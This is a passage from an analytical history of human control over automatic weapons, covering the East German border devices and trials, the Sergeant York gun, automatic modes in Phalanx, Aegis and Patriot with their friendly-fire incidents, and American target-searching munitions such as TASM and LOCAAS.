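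The wire now only detected contact. Soldiers had to go to the place, find whoever had touched the fence, and decide whether to shoot. This corresponds to approval for each engagement, except that a guard's rifle could not fire unless he pulled the trigger. A guard could see that the intruder was a deer or a colleague. Unlike the SM-70, he could also shout a warning, accept a surrender or miss on purpose.

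But the government had made much of the guards' decision about whether to shoot before they reached the fence. Their training taught them that people who left without permission were criminals and traitors. A soldier who stopped an escape could expect a medal and a cash bonus, and Schmole writes that the authorities ultimately treated every use of firearms as lawful. A new border law, in force from May 1982, incorporated the existing rules on shooting.

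People also misidentified those they shot. Freie Universität Berlin counted eight border guards shot dead on the inner German border after being mistaken for refugees. At night, a guard may see little more than a moving figure.

Guards continued to kill people after East Germany removed the mines. On 5 February 1989 they shot Chris Gueffroy at the Berlin Wall as he tried to escape with a friend. According to a school text from the publisher Klett, a bullet tore his heart muscle and he died within minutes. His friend was shot in the foot and sentenced to three years in prison for attempting to cross the border. Zeitgeschichte-online, a German history site, lists eight deaths at the Wall between 1986 and 1989, though not all were shootings.

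Berlin never had the SM-70, so these deaths cannot show what difference its removal made. Neither can the prosecutors' totals for the inner German border, because they combine all the years after August 1961. The removal ended deaths that no guard had decided on at the time. It is harder to say whether it also reduced the number of people who died, since someone a mine would have hit might have met a patrol instead.

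### The border trials

After reunification in 1990, German prosecutors had to decide whom to charge for deaths at the border. They could start with the soldier who fired when someone had been shot, but no soldier fired an SM-70. A state chemical works at Kapen, near Dessau, had made the device, soldiers had mounted it on orders, and the victim had set it off. If only the person who fired a weapon could be responsible, nobody would have been responsible for the deaths the SM-70 caused.

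German courts convicted three senior leaders over the deaths of people who had tried to flee: Heinz Kessler, the minister of defence, his deputy Fritz Streletz, and Egon Krenz, the president of the State Council. *Former East German Leaders Take Their Criminal Convictions to the European Court* (2000) gives their offices, and *Victors' Justice* describes the offence as being indirect principals to intentional homicide. An indirect principal commits a crime through other people. The idea suits a border where leaders set the policy, officers passed it on and soldiers carried it out, and it applies whether a soldier fired the shot or a wire set off an automatic device.

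The three men took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights, where the main issue was retroactive punishment. A state may not convict people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and the three had helped to run the state whose rules allowed the shootings. In *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the court's Grand Chamber upheld the prosecutions. Oxman and Rudolf (2001) report in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany and K.-H. W. v. Germany* that the decision on retroactive punishment was unanimous.

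Levits (2001) explained in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Levits* that the judgment rested on international law, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, and on East Germany's own law. The leaders therefore could not rely on how their own government had applied that law at the border.

On the same day, in *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), the court also found no violation in Germany's prosecution of a former soldier. A soldier could therefore be guilty of a killing he had been ordered to carry out, as could the leaders who gave the orders.

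Klaus Schroeder, who led the research at Freie Universität Berlin, said that the political and military leaders had received only lenient sentences. He said the trials of border police and guards who had demonstrably shot refugees dead on the inner German border ended in acquittals or suspended sentences.

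## Operator consent and automatic modes in American air defence, 1977 to 2026

In August 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that fired only when a soldier pulled the trigger. But its computer could choose the target, and sometimes changed it while the soldier was firing. East Germany had cleared the last mines from its border the month before, and its remaining weapons there also needed a guard to fire them.

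### The Sergeant York

The US Army began the Sergeant York programme in February 1977 to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying attack aircraft. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the army planned to buy 614 of the weapons for $4.04 billion. Each had a crew of three and two 40-millimetre guns aimed by a radar and a computer. To save time, the army wanted to use parts that already worked elsewhere. Ford Aerospace, which won the contract in May 1981, used an old tank chassis and a version of the F-16 fighter's radar.

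In the most automatic mode, Radar Auto, the computer ranked the targets within range, turned the turret towards the highest-priority one and worked out how far ahead of it to aim. The gunner watched through a sight and pulled the trigger. In the other modes, the gunner or the squad leader first chose a target by marking it on the radar display with a pointer or aiming a laser rangefinder at it.

*Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989) analysed 271 engagements from the gun's mock battles in 1985, in which crews pulled the trigger without live ammunition. The gun was supposed to fire within seven seconds of a target appearing.

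| Who chose the target | Engagements | Average time to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, in Radar Auto mode | 3 | 6.7 seconds |
| Computer, without any action by the crew | 43 | 7.9 seconds |
| Crew, mainly with the radar pointer | 155 | 19.8 seconds |
| Crew, mainly with the laser or optical sight | 66 | 14.5 seconds |

Three engagements are too few for a reliable average, but the 43 in which the computer picked a target without a prompt from the crew were nearly as fast. Crews who used the pointer met the seven-second requirement only three times out of 155. Choosing a target by hand therefore added about 12 seconds, enough time for a helicopter to fire and drop back behind a hill.

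After the computer signalled that the gun was ready, the crew took an average of 0.7 seconds to fire if the computer had chosen the target, and between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds if a crew member had chosen it. These figures do not include all of the gunner's thinking time, because he could study the target through the sight while the computer was still calculating, but 0.7 seconds is too short to check a doubtful identification.

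Babbitt and colleagues found that the computer could also switch targets on its own while the gunner held the trigger down, and that a gunner who was not extremely alert would go on firing at the new one. Gunners often noticed, released the trigger briefly to confirm that the new target was hostile, and then fired again. The crew gave consent by holding down the trigger, so consent to one target could carry over to another. Under the Pentagon's later definitions, the gun could change from semi-autonomous to autonomous during a single burst.

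### Why the Pentagon cancelled the gun

From December 1984 to May 1985 the army tested the Sergeant York against 163 specifications in its contract. The gun met 141, but the failures were serious. The system that powered and moved the guns ran for 36 hours between breakdowns instead of the required 260. The gun also failed two specifications for correctly identifying certain incoming objects, but the details were secret.

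From April to June the army staged mock battles to compare the Sergeant York gun with the older Vulcan. To count as effective, the Sergeant York had to reduce the protected force's losses to air attack by 27 to 36 per cent compared with the Vulcan. One group of army evaluators examined more than 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft and judged the gun ineffective. Another army agency left out trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the standard. The army's official position was that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan but still had shortcomings.

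The Pentagon's independent test office, which Congress had created in 1983, reviewed the same data. It found that the gun was only a marginal improvement and did not adequately protect the troops. Helicopters could attack from beyond its range. The gun was ready for use at most 64 per cent of the time, against a requirement of 90 per cent, and GAO reports an army estimate of only 33 per cent once delays for spare parts and paperwork were included. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the office's director, John Krings, had written to a congressman that the live-fire tests in June had significant limitations.

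Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger accepted the test office's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. He suggested that the guns never had the range to hit Soviet helicopters armed with modern missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). By then the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns, Time reported, or about $28 million each. GAO counted 64 delivered. Weinberger said that cancelling the programme would save another $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). DIVAD, short for "division air defense", was the gun's other name.

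GAO found that the programme's costs had stayed fairly stable because the army had agreed prices in advance for the first three orders, so a cost overrun was not the reason it ended. Those prices expired on fixed dates, which gave officials a reason to order guns before they knew whether the guns worked. Weinberger defended the overlap between testing and production as necessary when the need was urgent. *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) cites a congressional source who said that, under this system, half the weapons had been paid for by the time anyone tested them realistically.

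The official reasons for cancelling DIVAD did not include the fact that a computer chose the targets. Automation mattered because parts of it worked badly, and because no computer could reliably predict where a turning aircraft would be when the shell arrived. If a shell takes four seconds to arrive, an aircraft that starts a 3 g turn as the gun fires (a sideways acceleration of about 29 metres per second squared) will be ½ × 29 × 4² ≈ 230 metres from the predicted point. *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (Washington Monthly, 1984) reports that James Maloney, the general in charge of the programme, admitted this limit. The magazine preferred guns aimed by eye because a gunner can see which way an aircraft's nose points and guess its next turn, although the gunner's shells take just as long to arrive.

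Two anecdotes about the gun are better known than its test results. One is that it locked on to a latrine fan. Washington Monthly printed this in November 1984 and credited a reporter for the trade publication *Defense Week*. Ford officials had called the reporter and asked him to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead, which suggests that they objected to the description and not to the story. The story is also technically plausible, because the radar detected movement and a fan's blades move.

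The other anecdote is that the guns swung round towards a stand full of important visitors. Today I Found Out's *Forgotten History* (2017) dates this to 1982, two years before Ford delivered its first production gun. Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* places it after tests in the mid-1980s and adds several minor injuries, without giving a source. This story is too inconsistent to use as evidence, although the story of the fan has a traceable origin. GAO's account of the tests mentions neither anecdote, but it records that drivers had no audible warning that the turret was about to turn, which was dangerous if a driver had his head out of the hatch.

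There was better evidence of poor testing. Before a test in July 1984, the army fitted a target helicopter with devices that strengthened its radar echo. Washington Monthly reports that the gun could not find the helicopter when it carried one device, and finally hit it when it carried four. The army said the devices were meant to imitate larger Soviet helicopters. GAO called the test inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and there were few results.

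### Automatic modes on Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Three other air-defence systems of the same period are still in service. Each lets its crew choose between approving every engagement and letting the computer fire unless somebody stops it.

The navy began installing the Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, in 1980. It is a ship's last defence against missiles that have come within a few kilometres. In manual mode it finds and tracks a target but fires only when an operator orders it to. In automatic mode it fires at any object whose speed and course match its settings, unless the operator orders it to hold fire. The Phalanx does not send the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer, so a friendly pilot's safety depends on those settings and on the operator.

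Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can follow many more targets over a much larger area. Before a battle, the crew can write rules, known as doctrine statements, for tracked objects with a certain speed, height or direction. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that such a rule can alert the crew, prepare an engagement for their approval or fire automatically. A separate switch can block all missile launches.

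The army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless the operator vetoes the launch. A crew may use automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave only seconds to respond, while still approving each shot at an aircraft.

Cook classes both Phalanx and Patriot as "human on the loop" weapons, but the term describes only their automatic modes. Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, as Work points out, but that helps only if someone notices in time that the mode is wrong for the situation.

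Both modes have led to accidents. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had not put the ship's Phalanx in automatic mode, and it did not fire. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun aimed at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse the missile's radar, and a few rounds hit the Missouri.

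### Weapons control orders

American commanders can limit what a crew may attack, without having to approve each shot, by issuing one of three weapons control orders. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

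"Weapons tight" and "weapons free" differ mainly in how a crew treats an aircraft that nobody can identify. If an aircraft's radio equipment has failed and it does not answer an electronic challenge, a crew under "weapons tight" has to leave it alone, while a crew under "weapons free" may shoot it down. "Free" can make sense when no friendly aircraft are flying, and "tight" when many are. In choosing between them, the commander decides in advance whether to risk shooting down a friendly aircraft or letting an enemy one through.

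These orders do not depend on the weapon's mode. A crew under "weapons tight" might approve each shot or let the computer fire at tracks that meet the standard for a hostile target. The orders also leave a wide exception for self-defence, which applies even under "hold". If a computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile flying at the battery, the crew can believe that the exception applies, as happened with a British aircraft in 2003.

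### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers authorised the attack. The ship's Aegis system did not fire automatically.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner flew towards the ship along a commercial air route. Since the attack on the Stark a year earlier, American captains in the Gulf had clearer permission to fire at a threat before it attacked them.

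The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported an F-14, a fighter that Iran also flew, and told the captain it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The inquiry traced part of the mistake to the way the crew used the equipment. An operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his device was still checking the area around the airport after the airliner had left. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether the airliner was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display to find out.

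Rogers told his superior, the commander of the American task force in the region, that he intended to fire if the aircraft came closer. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The crew sent radio warnings but received no reply. Rogers then turned the key that allowed the ship to fire, and two missiles destroyed the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff.

The captain had seven minutes, far longer than the 25 seconds the operator has in the example of the missile attack on an air base. But he was also directing a gun battle, and every minute brought new reports that seemed to confirm the threat. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same track and concluded that it was not a threat, so the information available allowed a decision not to fire.

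The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the mistaken reports largely to stress and to the tendency to interpret information to fit expectations. It recommended better displays, including a clearer indication of altitude changes. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had misclassified both aircraft. A third aircraft escaped. All three incidents happened within two weeks.

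On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar and would have been aimed at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic challenge, received no answer and fired, killing the two airmen aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

A British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were meant to cover missiles worldwide, not only the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had no direct data link to other units that might have identified the aircraft. The crew had about one minute to decide. The board thought the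 computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited.

The crew had approved this launch. They followed the rules for self-defence and acted on the computer's classification, and they had almost no other evidence to check it against. The board criticised their training, which had taught them to recognise general types of threat but not to spot false alarms.

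Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 fighter. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile that damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. This time a person made the final mistake, but the radar lock had given him reason to think he was under attack.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 fighter near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. After the loss of the Tornado, the army had become more cautious about keeping launchers ready to fire. In Scharre's account, a headquarters officer saw the apparent missile and ordered the launchers made ready, but did not order them to fire. That order was supposed to leave the officer another moment to decide, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

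The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The arrangement was designed for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were in the air. The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged.

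Even a small error rate matters when aircraft greatly outnumber missiles. Suppose the computer mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, and each flight passes only one battery. The 41,000 flights would then produce about four false missile warnings alongside nine real ones. Almost a third of the warnings would be false, although the computer was right about 99.99 per cent of the aircraft. An operator who has learned that the system is almost always correct could easily overlook how often its missile warnings are false.

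The board recommended more reliable identification of friendly aircraft, better information sharing between units and more operator control over the system. The army changed the Patriot's software, equipment and procedures, and asked John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to study the crews.

### Over-reliance on automation

Over-reliance on automation means depending on a machine more than its performance justifies. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this "misuse" and called the opposite error, ignoring a machine that is right, "disuse". A person may over-rely on a computer by accepting a wrong answer or by failing to watch it because it has rarely been wrong.

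Hawley argued that the Patriot's design encouraged this. When the computer does almost everything, the crew spends long periods watching a screen and gets little practice in judging tracks. Then, for perhaps one minute in a month, they have to recognise that the computer is wrong and stop it. He also criticised training that rehearsed a fixed set of steps, because a soldier can carry them out correctly without understanding when the system is likely to fail. He wanted the army to keep the automatic mode but have fewer, better-trained operators decide when to use it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he was still criticising how the army trained its operators.

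His explanation fits the Tornado, whose destruction began with a wrong classification that the Patriot crew accepted, but it does not fit Flight 655. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the ship's crew reported that it was descending. If they had relied more on the recorded data, they would probably have recognised the climb. Their mistake was closer to what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, although they did not deliberately reject the data.

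### Would more human control or better automation have helped?

The F/A-18 case supports requiring a human decision before every attack. The officer who ordered the launchers to be made ready had not yet ordered an attack, and a separate approval would have given him or the battery's crew another chance to stop it. A short delay could also have saved the Tornado, but human approval alone did not save it or the airliner. A second approval adds little if both people rely on the same wrong information. The captain of the Vincennes had the agreement of a senior officer, who was elsewhere and depended on the ship's own mistaken reports.

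These incidents also give a one-sided picture of human judgement, because when an operator rightly refuses to fire, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry. The captain of the Sides is a rare documented exception, and we know his opinion only because another ship fired. We cannot tell from accident reports alone how often operators have saved friendly aircraft.

Work draws the opposite lesson from Flight 655. He blames overload among the ship's commanders and argues that automation that combined and processed the data might have prevented the attack. This is plausible for the altitude, because a computer could have compared successive readings and displayed a warning that the aircraft was climbing, contrary to what the ship's crew had reported. It might also have compared the track with the airline timetable, although a late departure would have made the match less certain.

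But automation that checks a crew's reports is different from automation that fires. If the Vincennes had been in automatic mode with a rule to attack unidentified aircraft approaching the ship, Aegis could have destroyed the airliner even if nobody had mistaken its altitude. The Patriot computer supplied the wrong identity in 2003, so giving it more authority would have made that error more dangerous. Work's argument supports better identification, but it is a much weaker case for removing the operator's approval.

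The same problem arose again in December 2024 on the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had far better computers than the Vincennes. After an attack by the Houthi movement in Yemen, the cruiser fired at two American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to their aircraft carrier over the Red Sea. It shot one down, and both crew members ejected and survived. A navy investigation published in December 2025 found that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship missiles. It faulted the captain's decision to fire and also found problems with the equipment for identifying and tracking friendly aircraft.

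A data link to another unit or a telephone call to the headquarters that controls friendly flights can give an operator independent evidence before he approves a shot. A better display may be enough if the computer already holds the right data, as Aegis did in 1988. Adding another button would have made little difference to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

### Why these systems stayed in service

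The Pentagon kept Aegis and Patriot after they were involved in mistaken attacks that killed 293 people, but cancelled the Sergeant York, which had killed nobody by mistake in combat. The main reason was how well the systems did their intended work. The Pentagon's test office found the Sergeant York little better than the Vulcan that the army already had. Aegis and Patriot could defend against missiles that no older American system could handle nearly as well, and the Phalanx gave ships a last defence if others failed. In 2003 the army credited Patriot with destroying nearly all the Iraqi missiles it engaged. Withdrawing it after the accidents would have left troops in Kuwait exposed to further missile attacks.

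The army could also change the Patriot without giving it up, by revising the computer's classification rules, keeping launchers on standby or requiring approval for more types of target. A faulty mode did not make the whole system useless, whereas the Sergeant York could not hit a helicopter beyond its range in any mode. German forces later bought automatic guns to defend their bases, also because there is little time to stop incoming rockets and shells. The Pentagon's directive exempts supervised defences for the same reason.

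The weapons' defensive purpose made them easier to accept, but they still endangered others. The Vincennes shot down an airliner crossing the area it was defending, and Patriot shot down the Tornado as it flew home to a base that Patriot was protecting.

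## American munitions that search for their own targets, 1980 to 2011

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot engage approaching targets, and their crews are close enough to turn the automatic mode off. From around 1980 the American forces also worked on munitions that would fly out and search for a target far beyond the sight of whoever launched them. Of the five main programmes, only the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile entered service as its designers had intended, and the navy stopped using it after about a decade. The others were a missile that circled until radars switched on, a submunition that searched for tanks, and two small missiles that used a laser to search for vehicles.

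### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

The navy began developing the Tomahawk family in the early 1970s as a long-range weapon against ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the anti-ship version, the TASM, arrived on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. The TASM could fly 250 nautical miles (460 kilometres), while the Harpoon, the navy's other new anti-ship missile, initially had a range of 30 miles. A ship's radar could not detect a target 250 nautical miles away, so the crew depended on reports from an aircraft, a submarine or another ship.

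Before firing an anti-ship Tomahawk, the crew chose an enemy ship, worked out its direction and estimated its distance. The missile flew towards the ship's expected position. According to a technical history, *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, it began to weave from side to side before reaching that point. It searched for enemy radar signals and used its own radar to lock on to a ship. According to Work, the search pattern covered everywhere the target could have reached at full speed since the launch.

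Work counts the TASM as an autonomous weapon. A crew that fired it at a known cruiser had chosen the target before launch, which would make the missile semi-autonomous by his own test. His classification still makes sense because the missile selected a radar echo, and if it found several ships it would have to settle on one without help.

### Why a larger search area raises the risk

At about 480 knots, the TASM took 31 minutes to fly its full range. In that time a ship moving at 30 knots could travel about 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of π × 15² ≈ 707 square nautical miles. If the missile flew only half its range, the ship had about 15 minutes to move, and the circle shrank to a quarter of that area, π × 7.5² ≈ 177 square nautical miles.

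Both figures are correct only if the crew knew the ship's exact position at launch. If the report was already 15 minutes old, the ship has 45 minutes to move during a 30-minute flight and the delay before it. It can travel 22.5 nautical miles in that time, and the area grows to about 1,590 square nautical miles. An error in the reported position also adds to the radius. With no delay but an error of 5 nautical miles, the radius for a 30-minute flight is 20 nautical miles and the area is about 1,257 square nautical miles.

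The larger the area the missile has to search, the more likely it is to hit a neutral ship instead of its target. If a busy sea has five neutral ships in every 1,000 square nautical miles, the smallest circle holds about one on average, the circle of 707 square nautical miles holds three or four, and the circle of 1,590 holds eight. If the missile attacked the first ship it found, and every ship was equally easy to find, its chance of hitting the right one would fall from about one in two in the smallest circle to less than one in four in the second and one in nine in the largest.

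The real missile probably did better than this, because the enemy was more likely to be in some parts of the circle than in others, and a warship's radar gives off signals that a merchant ship's does not. But a captain who expected an attack could switch his radars off, and a large tanker can return a stronger radar echo than a destroyer. A neutral ship outside the circle at launch could also sail into it while the missile was in flight, and the launching crew had no data link to call the missile back.

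To avoid hitting neutral ships, a crew therefore had to know about all the traffic within the missile's reach, as well as the enemy's position. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the TASM's short career largely to the lack of this knowledge. The fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and the missile was slow enough for a fast ship to move a long way before it arrived. The navy took all the TASMs off its warships in 1994 and later converted them to newer versions, according to CSIS, a Washington research centre. The Soviet fleet, their main intended target, was by then no longer the threat for which the navy had bought them.

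The explanation concerns the information the navy could give the missile, and it fits what the navy did next. The navy planned a replacement for attacking both ships and land targets, and considered giving it automatic target recognition and a data link, but cancelled the work in May 1996 because it cost too much. The 2004 Tomahawk has a satellite link that lets a crew redirect it to a different target in flight. A later version can attack moving ships, and *Iran conflict 2026* (Sauer and Fabey, 2026) reports that an American destroyer may have fired it in that year's war.

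### Tacit Rainbow and the BAT submunition

Northrop developed Tacit Rainbow in the 1980s as a small jet-powered missile to attack air-defence radars. Existing missiles homed in on a radar's signal, and crews had learned to switch off their radars when they saw one coming. Tacit Rainbow was to circle over an area until a radar switched on again. The missile would select which radar to attack and when, within the area and types of radar that people had chosen.

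A radar signal is better evidence of what a target is than an echo from a ship, because each radar model transmits in its own way. Relying on this signal also made the missile less likely to attack a truck or a bus, since these do not transmit like an air-defence radar. But the signal shows only what kind of radar is operating, and opposing armies may use the same model. The missile also could not check who was standing beside the radar.

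The Pentagon cancelled the Tacit Rainbow missile in 1991. Historians usually attribute the decision to rising costs and technical trouble, and the dense Soviet-built air defences of central Europe were ceasing to be a threat that same year. These are ordinary reasons to cancel a weapon, so the decision is poor evidence that anyone objected to letting a missile choose its target.

The BAT ("Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology") was a gliding submunition for the army's long-range ATACMS missile. Soldiers would fire the missile at a group of armoured vehicles, and it would release several BATs above them. Each BAT would search for a vehicle and attack it. Work says one ATACMS was to carry six BATs up to 190 miles. According to other descriptions, a shorter-range version was to carry 13.

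Work counts this design as semi-autonomous, like the CBU-105 bomb, but the distance meant that the BAT had to do a good deal of searching. If the missile took five minutes to arrive, a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour would have travelled 2.5 kilometres and could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometres. The BAT could also have reached any other column in that area.

The army never fielded the ATACMS version of BAT. A plausible but undocumented reason is that the long columns of tanks it was meant to attack had become a less likely target after the Cold War. The army replaced the submunition's automatic search with a seeker that follows a laser beam, named the result Viper Strike and dropped it from drones. BAT was designed to select its own target, but Viper Strike needed a person to choose a particular vehicle and keep a laser pointed at it. This change also suited the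 wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy rarely had tanks and often stood close to civilians.

### LOCAAS and the search for missile launchers

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, began in 1990 as a joint project of the army and the air force, according to the *Background* slide in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *LOCAAS Industry Day* (1998), a briefing for possible contractors. Work writes that the programme came out of the Gulf War of 1991, when coalition aircraft had great difficulty finding Iraq's Scud launchers. Iraq fired these ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from vehicles that drove away and hid after each shot. The war gave the existing programme its best-known purpose, which was to find such launchers.

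The early LOCAAS was an anti-tank glider. By 1996 its engineers were also planning a version with a small jet engine, which could search for longer. It was less than a metre long, and its seeker swept a laser over the ground to build a three-dimensional picture of each object. The recognition software compared the picture with a library of permitted targets. The air force's *Powered Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (P-LOCAAS)* (1998), an invitation to bid for the work, listed missile launchers, air defences and armoured vehicles as targets.

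Before launch, people would choose the search area, the types of target and the time allowed. LOCAAS would then find an object, identify it, decide to attack it and pick the point to aim at. The programme's manager, Kenneth Edwards, told an air force magazine that it could distinguish military targets from civilian vehicles and would destroy itself if it found nothing (Barela 1996, *Anti-armor Einstein*). Edwards said the self-destruction was for secrecy, but it also limited how long the munition could stay dangerous.

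A laser picture shows a vehicle's shape, from which software may work out the model but not the owner. The magazine therefore overstated what LOCAAS could do when it said the weapon decided that a vehicle "belongs to an enemy". In 1991, for example, Syria fought in the coalition against Iraq, and both countries had Soviet-designed tanks and Scud launchers. Only the person who chose the search area could know that no friendly unit with such vehicles was inside it.

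Published figures for the search area differ by a factor of three. *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, gives 33 square nautical miles. The laboratory's *Critical Targets* slide gives up to 100 square nautical miles for four munitions from one dispenser, or 25 for each. The bidding rules, the laboratory's *Supplemental Information Annex*, specified more than 50 square kilometres at a rate of at least 4 square kilometres a minute. The last column below shows how long each search would take at that rate.

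| Source | Stated search area | In square kilometres | Minutes at 4 sq km a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, minimum | 50 sq km | 50 | 12.5 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, a quarter of the area for four | 25 sq nautical miles | 86 | 21 |
| FAS | 33 sq nautical miles | 113 | 28 |
| Barela | 750 metres by 100 miles | 121 | 30 |
| Work | 62 sq miles | 161 | 40 |

The figures may be consistent, because LOCAAS could use any fuel left after reaching the area for the search. The laboratory's figure is a minimum, and the others are closer to the munition's best possible performance. Work's figure is best read as an upper limit, because he combines the largest area with a 70-mile flight to reach it. At about 100 metres a second that flight takes 19 minutes, so the whole mission would last almost an hour. The laboratory's minimum was 50 minutes in total, including 20 for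 searching.

### How the air force planned to count mistakes

The laboratory set out two main measures for the seeker and its software. The first was the share of real targets that LOCAAS correctly reported when it came across them. The second, the "false target attack rate", divided the number of wrong reports by the area searched:

false target attack rate = false target reports ÷ total area searched

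The expected number of mistakes on a mission is this rate multiplied by the area searched. If the software makes one false report in every 500 square kilometres, a search of 50 square kilometres would produce 0.1 false reports on average, or one in every ten missions. With the same seeker and software, a search of 161 square kilometres would produce 0.32, or about one in every three missions. The TASM had the same problem at sea, but land has many more objects that can be mistaken for a target.

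The rate of attacks on false targets that the air force was prepared to accept is in a classified appendix, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it was. The public definition of a false target is very broad, covering civilian vehicles, natural objects such as rocks, and military vehicles that were not on the list for that mission. If a munition sent to find missile launchers attacked an enemy tank, that counted as a mistake, just as an attack on a bus did. The rate was a sensible way for the air force to measure wasted munitions, but it did not measure the danger to civilians, because two versions of the software with the same rate could differ greatly in how many civilian vehicles they attacked.

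The measures also conflict, because software that accepts a rough match will find more hidden launchers but mistake more lorries for launchers. The laboratory acknowledged this difficulty in *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, which says that searching a wide area required better recognition software to limit false alarms.

To keep the tests fair, the laboratory's own staff were to score them, and the laboratory could hold back half of the sensor data so that a contractor could not adjust its software to fit it. One planned flight was to send LOCAAS after a Scud launcher that carried no missile and stood among other vehicles, including a bus. This was a harder and more useful test than the glider version's last flight. In that flight, Warwick reported in *Flight International*, LOCAAS picked out a Scud launcher from a group of tanks, which have a very different shape.

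### A setback in 1997 and the flight tests

LOCAAS lost its first chance to reach the troops early in 1997. In December 1996, the munitions staff at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida had received orders to propose it for a joint demonstration with the army and the Pentagon's missile-defence organisation. The demonstration would have left the forces with some working munitions. The command in charge of the air force's fighters and bombers ranked the proposal above all others it sponsored.

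In May 1997 a Pentagon group nicknamed the Breakfast Club dropped LOCAAS in its final ranking. The laboratory's *Powered LOCAAS ACTD* slide lists three reasons: the group doubted that the laser seeker and recognition software were mature, the plan for using the munition needed more work, and the army would not pay.

The laboratory disputed the first reason, arguing in *Program Status / Next Steps* that tests had already shown the components to be mature. But in its own 1998 bidding rules, it called the seeker and software the riskiest part of the programme. The doubts were reasonable, because a component may work well by itself and still fail once the munition is flying and has to search real countryside.

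The air force continued development alone. It increased its own funding and ranked LOCAAS first among its weapons demonstrations, according to the laboratory's *Powered LOCAAS ATD*. In December 1998 it gave Lockheed Martin a $32.9 million contract, due to end in December 2001. The first complete test, in which LOCAAS searched for a target by itself and destroyed it, did not take place until March 2003, according to the reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*. Lockheed Martin (2003) reported that in a test that October the munition started its engine in flight, identified the correct target and flew to the point where a warhead would have detonated.

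*Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* explains that the company added a two-way satellite link to its LOCAAS munition because an attack without any chance for an operator to intervene was undesirable in many situations. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reports that the munition was the air force's first priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on putting a person "in the loop".

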